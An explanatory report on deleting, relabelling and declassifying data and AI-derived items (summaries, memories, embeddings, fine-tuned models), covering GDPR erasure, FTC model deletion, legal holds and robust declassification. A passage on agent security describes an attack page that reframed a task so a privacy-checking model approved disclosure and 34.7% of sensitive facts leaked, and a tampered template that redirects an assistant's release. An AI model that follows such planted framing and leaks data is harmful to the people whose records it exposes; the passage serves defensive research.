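An organisation can refuse to delete personal data if it needs the data for free expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research in the public interest, or legal claims. If one of the new engineers leaves and asks for her records to be deleted, the company may have to keep her payroll data for tax purposes but delete the welcome note.

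Article 17 doesn't specify what this means for a model trained on the note. Bogen and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often assume the right extends to trained models, but that lawyers still debate this. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to delete an entire model because one of the thousands of people in its training data asked for erasure.

For the 2026 report, 32 authorities questioned 764 organisations about how they handle erasure. The EDPB rated overall compliance as "average". Some organisations used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data, and many had trouble with backups. These problems involved ordinary records, which are much easier to delete than anything in a model's weights.

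### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model isn't necessarily anonymous just because it consists only of numbers. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and someone may be able to extract it.

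A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or that its answers could reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They decide case by case, based on the developer's documentation and tests. A model built to reveal personal data from its training set, or to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

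This standard differs from the strict definition of unlearning because it depends on what people can get out of a model. A model could pass even if a deleted file still slightly influences its weights, so an approximate method could be enough in principle. But a developer would have a hard time showing that its method was enough if a reworded prompt or routine compression brought the data back.

The opinion also mentions unlearning as a way to reduce harm. A developer could let people report that a model has reproduced their data, then try to remove the data from the model. The EDPB lists this among extra safeguards that can support a developer's case for using the data in the first place. It doesn't say that approximate unlearning satisfies an erasure request.

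### When the training itself was unlawful

If a developer had no legal basis for using personal data in training, people can ask the developer to erase it, and regulators can order erasure even if nobody asks. Regulators can also fine the developer or temporarily restrict its use of the data. The EDPB says they may order the developer to delete the unlawfully used part of a dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

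The opinion distinguishes three situations after unlawful training:

| What happens next | How the earlier breach affects later use |
|---|---|
| The developer uses the model, which still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the later use is unlawful too |
| Another organisation uses the model, which still contains personal data | Regulators consider whether that organisation properly checked how the developer had trained it |
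| The developer first makes the model anonymous | The breach should not affect later use, though the GDPR still covers new personal data that the system handles |

The third situation gives a developer a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous, because it could then keep using the model, though it might still have to pay a fine for the original breach.

In July 2026 the EDPB published two more sets of draft guidelines, one on anonymisation and one on web scraping. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) says that, under the first set, data may still be personal if someone could single out a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover training data that developers collect from websites. Privacy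 World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) says the EDPB acknowledges in these guidelines that a model can't easily unlearn what it has learned, but doesn't always adjust its requirements to match. White's *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* reports that the public could comment on both drafts until 30 October.

### US orders to delete whole models

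The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models they built with wrongly obtained data. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement*. The order against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users, covered algorithms that came from the data "in whole or in part", according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

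The FTC used similar wording in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company. Everalbum had allegedly promised to use facial recognition only on the photos of customers who opted in, and to delete photos when customers closed their accounts, but did neither. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, who said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Everalbum had 90 days to delete the affected models, and Mintz reports that the company later confirmed the deletion.

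CyberScoop counted five such cases between 2019 and the FTC's 2023 settlements with Amazon. One of those settlements required Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

These orders avoid the technical problem of unlearning by removing the entire model. But a company can comply only if it knows which models used the data. The words "in whole or in part" cover roughly the same models as a lineage closure, because a model is included even if the data contributed only a little to it.

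The FTC now seems less willing to require deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that the settlement required no deletion. On the same day, commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he didn't rule them out.

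According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai said in April that it had deleted three million photos and every model trained on them, although the FTC hadn't accused it of wrongdoing. It didn't say how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

### When a court forbids deletion

The law can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the court wanted to find out whether users who had infringed copyright were especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, as MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025)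 reports.

According to OpenAI's post *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data at all. If Alice had deleted a chat containing her door code from a Plus account that June, the chat would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

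OpenAI and the news organisations later agreed to end the general duty to preserve chats. The court approved this on 9 October 2025, and the duty ended retroactively on 26 September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The company also had to keep preserving chats from certain accounts, which Willison (2025) describes as those flagged by the New York Times. In late October, OpenAI said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September.

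The order also raised a question under European law, because Article 17's exception for legal obligations covers only duties imposed by EU or member state law, not by a US court. The exception for legal claims might have applied instead. OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't meet its privacy standards.

A *legal hold*, a duty to preserve evidence, is a particular problem for systems that delete data by destroying an encryption key. If a company destroys the key to a message and everything derived from it, it can't recover the data when a court later asks for the evidence. The software needs to check for a legal hold before it destroys a key. If there is one, it can move the data to restricted storage and stop the assistant from using it until the hold ends.

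## Lowering, raising and revoking labels after the fact

A source's restrictions can change while the source stays in place. The company might publish its pay scales to all staff, decide that the June launch is a secret, or take Carol off the salary file's access list when she changes jobs. Derivatives that the assistant made before the change may then have outdated labels and reader sets.

A label that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, so software should apply new restrictions to derivatives immediately but can lift old ones more slowly.

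### Four questions about a release

*Declassification* is an authorised decision to lower or remove a restriction. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the research on such decisions by four questions. For the salary file, a company could answer them like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What may get out? | The starting salary, but nothing else in the file |
| Who decides? | Alice, on behalf of HR |
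| Where in the system can it get out? | Only through the program that publishes pay scales |
| When? | After the board approves the new scales |

A policy that answers only one of these questions can fail badly. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a rule that lets a system reveal, for logging, at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The rule limits what the system reveals but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who can pick them could request different digits each time and soon learn the whole number.

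### Robust declassification

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, turn the "who" question into a precise condition. A release is *robust* if an attacker can't affect what information the system releases, or whether it releases any. Their example is a one-line program in which z is secret and y is public:

`if x then y := declassify(z)`

An attacker who can change x decides whether the program releases the secret, and one who can change z can copy a different secret into it for the program to release instead. If the attacker can change neither, tampering with the system reveals no more than watching it.

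Suppose Alice lets the assistant publish one field from the planning files, the number of engineers each launch needs. The assistant looks up the field's name in a shared template that Bob can edit. If Bob changes "engineers needed" to "starting pay", the assistant publishes €80,000 under the approval Alice gave for the number of engineers. The release is robust only if Bob can't change the field's name or contents.

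Any text an AI assistant reads could serve the same role as Bob's template. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires that outside content can never expand an agent's permissions by itself. Shim and colleagues used real Gmail and Notion accounts to test PrivacyChecker, a defence in which a model judges whether each disclosure is appropriate. The attacker's page described the task as coordinating a patient's treatment. The model accepted that description and allowed the disclosure, and 34.7% of the sensitive facts leaked. With FlowSeal, whose checker sees only the protected records and the proposed text, none leaked. PrivacyChecker's verdicts were also only advisory, so the attacker's wording may not explain the whole difference.

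Strict robustness would rule out some useful programs. For example, a password check has to depend on what an untrusted person types, and even a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else. Myers and colleagues therefore allow *endorsement*, an explicit step that treats an untrusted input as trusted. If Bob asks how many engineers a launch needs, the software could check that he named a real launch and then endorse his request.

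Robustness doesn't make a release wise, either. If Alice approves the wrong file, a robust system will reliably release the wrong file.

### When the salary file's label falls

If the company publishes its pay scales to all staff, the salary file becomes Internal and Bob can open it. The software then has to recalculate the join for each derivative from the current labels of all its sources, rather than copy the new label to everything made from the file. The last row below is a hiring note that the assistant wrote from the summary and a Confidential legal memo.

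| Derivative | Original sources | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, memory entry and embedding | Salary file, roadmap | Confidential | Internal |
| Fine-tuned model | Salary file, roadmap | Confidential | Internal |
| Hiring note | Salary file, roadmap, legal memo | Confidential | Confidential |

If the software calculates each item's label from its direct inputs, it has to update the labels in lineage order. It can't correctly label the hiring note until it has updated the summary's label.

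A new calculation can also undo a deliberate decision. The report based on the budget sheet and the welcome note was Confidential because a classifier or a person had noticed what the two Internal files reveal together. A fresh join would make the report Internal. To prevent this, the software can store the extra restriction separately and include it every time:

label(d) = label(s₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(sₙ) ⊕ added(d)

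Here added(d) is any restriction someone placed on the derivative itself. The same rule should apply to reader sets, with an intersection instead of the join.

Releasing only part of a source is harder. If the salary file also listed bonuses, the company might publish the starting salary and keep the file Confidential. The summary's label wouldn't change, because its lineage points to the whole file rather than to the starting salary. The simplest solution is to put the starting salary in a new Internal file and have the assistant write a new summary from that file and the roadmap.

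### When a source's label rises

Suppose the launch becomes a secret, so the company raises the roadmap's label to Confidential and removes Bob from its readers. The assistant had earlier used the roadmap to write a list of launch features, which was labeled Internal. The label on that list has to be raised too, along with the labels on everything the assistant made from the list.

The company can relabel the copies on its own systems, but Bob may already have emailed the list to a supplier. US officials have the same problem with classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010) requires an official who extends a classification to make reasonable attempts to notify all known holders of the information.

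The rules are much stricter once the government has properly released something to the public. The head of the agency must approve the reclassification of each document in writing, and the agency must be able to reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. That means knowing who most of the recipients are and being able to contact them. Where feasible, officials brief recipients who have no security clearance and ask them to sign an acknowledgement. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), a manual last changed in January 2025, adds that officials should ask them to return their copies.

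A company could follow the same approach if it recorded who received each derivative, which lineage records often don't show. It would also need to be careful about declaring success, because Chen and colleagues point out that proof of recovery has to cover every place where the information could come back into use, while one working path is enough to prove an attack. If the assistant refuses Bob's request for the feature list, the company has tested only one path.

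### When Carol loses access

In March Carol changes jobs and loses access to the salary file, but not to the roadmap. The summary's reader set changes as follows:

- Before: {Alice, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Bob, Carol} = {Alice, Carol}
- After: {Alice} ∩ {Alice, Bob, Carol} = {Alice}

The software has to revoke Carol's access to the summary, the memory entry, the embedding and the fine-tuned model, even though she asked for the summary and may count as its owner.

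The private memory of Carol's assistant is easy to overlook because nobody else can read it. If it contains the €160,000 entry, the assistant can keep using the figure when it answers her. A search index can also keep returning salary chunks to her until it next copies the file's permissions. Revoking access only prevents future reading, so Carol will still remember the figure.

### Storing a label or computing it at each read

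A system can calculate a derivative's label once and store it, or calculate it from lineage whenever someone asks for the item. The same choice applies to reader sets.

| | Stored once | Computed at each read |
|---|---|---|
| Work at each read | One lookup | One lookup per source |
| Work when a source changes | Update every derivative | None |
| New restriction takes effect | When the update reaches the derivative | At the next read |
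| Part of the lineage is missing | The old label stays, and later changes may not arrive | The label may fall without anyone deciding to lower it |
| A source's permissions are unavailable | Reading continues under the old label | The software has to refuse, or guess |

Computing labels at each read can take many lookups. In the whole-session memories that Ameur and colleagues tested, each memory came from 181.5 messages on average. A question that retrieves five such memories would need about 900 lookups, or fewer if the memories share sources. With stored labels, the system has to check derivatives when a source changes. If 10,000 derivatives depend on the roadmap, changing its label means checking all of them.

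The fourth row is the most dangerous. Suppose the platform deletes lineage after a year, and the summary loses its link to the salary file but keeps a newer link to the roadmap. A label computed from the remaining link would be Internal, so Bob could read the €80,000, even though the stored label would still be Confidential. A deleted source also has no label to look up, so the software should do as Tannen does and treat it as one that nobody may read.

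It is probably best to combine stored labels with permission checks at read time. The software can filter a search using stored labels and reader sets, then check the few results against their sources' current permissions, and show an item only if both checks allow it. New restrictions then apply at the next read as long as the lineage is complete, and a gap in the lineage can't lower any label. To lower a label, the software would have to finish a complete recalculation and then update the stored copy, so Bob would sometimes have to wait.

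### How the US government dates a derivative

Officials already do something similar with classified documents, which have a "Declassify On" line giving a date or event. The official who first classifies the information normally chooses a date within ten years, but can choose one up to 25 years away if necessary. Information that would identify a human intelligence source can stay classified for up to 75 years.

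The writer of a derivative copies this line from the source. If there are several sources, the writer uses the longest duration. A briefing based on one document classified until 2031 and another classified until 2040 stays classified until 2040, which is the join applied to time. If a source has no instruction, the writer counts 25 years from the source's date, or from the current date if the source is undated. An older rule for one agency, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires writers to check the source's current level where practicable, so that new documents don't start with outdated markings.

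Declassifying a source early doesn't automatically declassify the documents derived from it. The federal regulations on marking and declassification contain no rule that would do this, and a briefing based on the source keeps its own markings and declassification date. According to the Department of Defense, staff without declassification authority can change those markings if they follow guidance from an official who has it, but they must mark the information as declassified before anyone handles it as unclassified.

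When the date on the document arrives, the information is automatically declassified unless an official has extended the period. The department therefore requires holders to confirm that nobody has extended it, and to protect the document at its old level until they have confirmed this. Sandia National Laboratories also requires a review at this point. Declassified information needs a separate review before public release, because privacy law or another rule may still restrict it. A company could keep the same distinction, so that lowering the salary file to Internal lets Bob read it but not post it online.

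The regulations also require each derivative to list its sources. The list helps a reader of a briefing check whether its sources are still classified, but it doesn't help an official who has just upgraded a source find every briefing based on it.

### Can a summary, redaction or statistic have a lower label?

Shortening a document does not in itself make it less sensitive. A shorter or less detailed version is sometimes less sensitive than the original, but people often assume it always is.

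**Summaries** tend to keep the main point of their sources, which may be the sensitive part. US practice doesn't lower a marking because a text is shorter, and according to ClearanceJobs, only security officials can decide that a paraphrase should have a lower marking than its sources. In tests, having agents store key facts instead of whole messages cut the extraction of planted codes by about 60%, but a summary is much more likely to omit a random code than a salary.

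**Redaction** can justify a lower label if it removes everything sensitive. Deleting "€80,000" from a planning note isn't enough if the €160,000 stays. The Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to use approved methods that permanently remove classified text from the released copy, and Sandia National Laboratories requires a declassification review for redacted versions. If software removes the pay figures before an AI model sees the file, and someone approves the redacted copy as Internal, a summary of that copy can be Internal by the ordinary join. If the model reads the full file with an instruction to leave out pay, someone has to check the summary.

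**Statistics** can look harmless one at a time. Sabelfeld and Sands use average salary as an example of a figure that organisations may need to release, and ask whether someone could extract individual salaries from it. With two averages, it can be easy. If nine engineers earn €90,000 on average, and the average falls to €89,000 when a tenth joins, the newcomer earns:

10 × €89,000 − 9 × €90,000 = €80,000

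A label based on either average alone would not reflect this. Differential privacy can limit what such figures reveal about one person, but it makes them less exact.

### Putting a limit on what gets out

Sabelfeld and Sands describe a way to state exactly how much a release may reveal. The company divides the possible secrets into groups and allows Bob to learn only which group the real one is in. For any two salaries m and n, the condition is:

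if m and n are in the same group, then output(m) = output(n)

Suppose Bob knows that starting pay is one of 64 equally likely figures. If the company publishes only which of four equal-sized bands the figure falls in, he learns log₂ 4 = 2 bits and still has 16 possibilities. If the company puts all 64 figures in one band, he learns nothing.

Such a limit has to cover all the answers together. If an assistant tells Bob only whether pay is above a certain amount, each answer reveals at most one bit. But if Bob chooses the amounts, he can halve the possibilities with every question and learn the exact figure after six. If Alice fixes one amount in advance, Bob never learns more than one bit, however often he asks. So robustness affects how much leaks as well as who controls the leak.

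Changing the form of a secret doesn't by itself make it safe to release. Sabelfeld and Sands show that in this kind of model, permission to release a reversible transformation of a value amounts to permission to release the value itself.

These limits work well for numbers and fixed choices. For a free-text summary, nobody can easily list the possible secrets or say which groups the text distinguishes, so a person or a program has to read it.

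### Automatic release or a person

The US government requires a person to decide whether to declassify information. In the Department of Defense, that person must be a trained and authorised government employee acting with the permission of the organisation that produced the information. Contractors may recommend releases, but government staff must sample at least 5% of the records before making the formal decision.

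A sample of that size usually catches common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If ten of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of them. Human approval has other weaknesses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a user may not understand a permission prompt, and that an administrator may set a policy that allows too much.

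Reviewing with a model, as FlowSeal does, is faster. The whole system increased delay by 37% compared with an undefended agent and cost less than two cents more per run. GIF could make such reviews cheaper by pointing the model to the few phrases that matter most.

But FlowSeal's leak rates, at most 3.3% in the main tests, measure the whole system under particular attacks, not the checker's own error rate. Shim and colleagues didn't compare the checker with human reviewers. It misses some paraphrases and can block harmless text that merely mentions a protected record. They also expect that an attacker could split a secret across several messages that each look safe. Their proof that protected content can't reach outsiders holds except when the checker wrongly approves something.

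The main argument for automatic release is that an assistant may write thousands of summaries a day. If Alice has to approve each one, she will either delay them or stop reading them. But nobody can reliably take back a release, which is the argument for having a person approve it.

Software can handle many label changes, leaving far fewer for people to review. It can raise labels and remove readers without asking anyone. It can also lower a label when authorised people have lowered the labels of the sources, the lineage is complete and no added restriction remains, because those people have already made the decision about the information. For routine outputs, Alice can approve a fixed form once, such as the number of engineers per launch, and let a program fill it in. A person should decide whether free text can have a lower label than its current sources require, though a model can help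 by rejecting obvious failures before Alice sees them.
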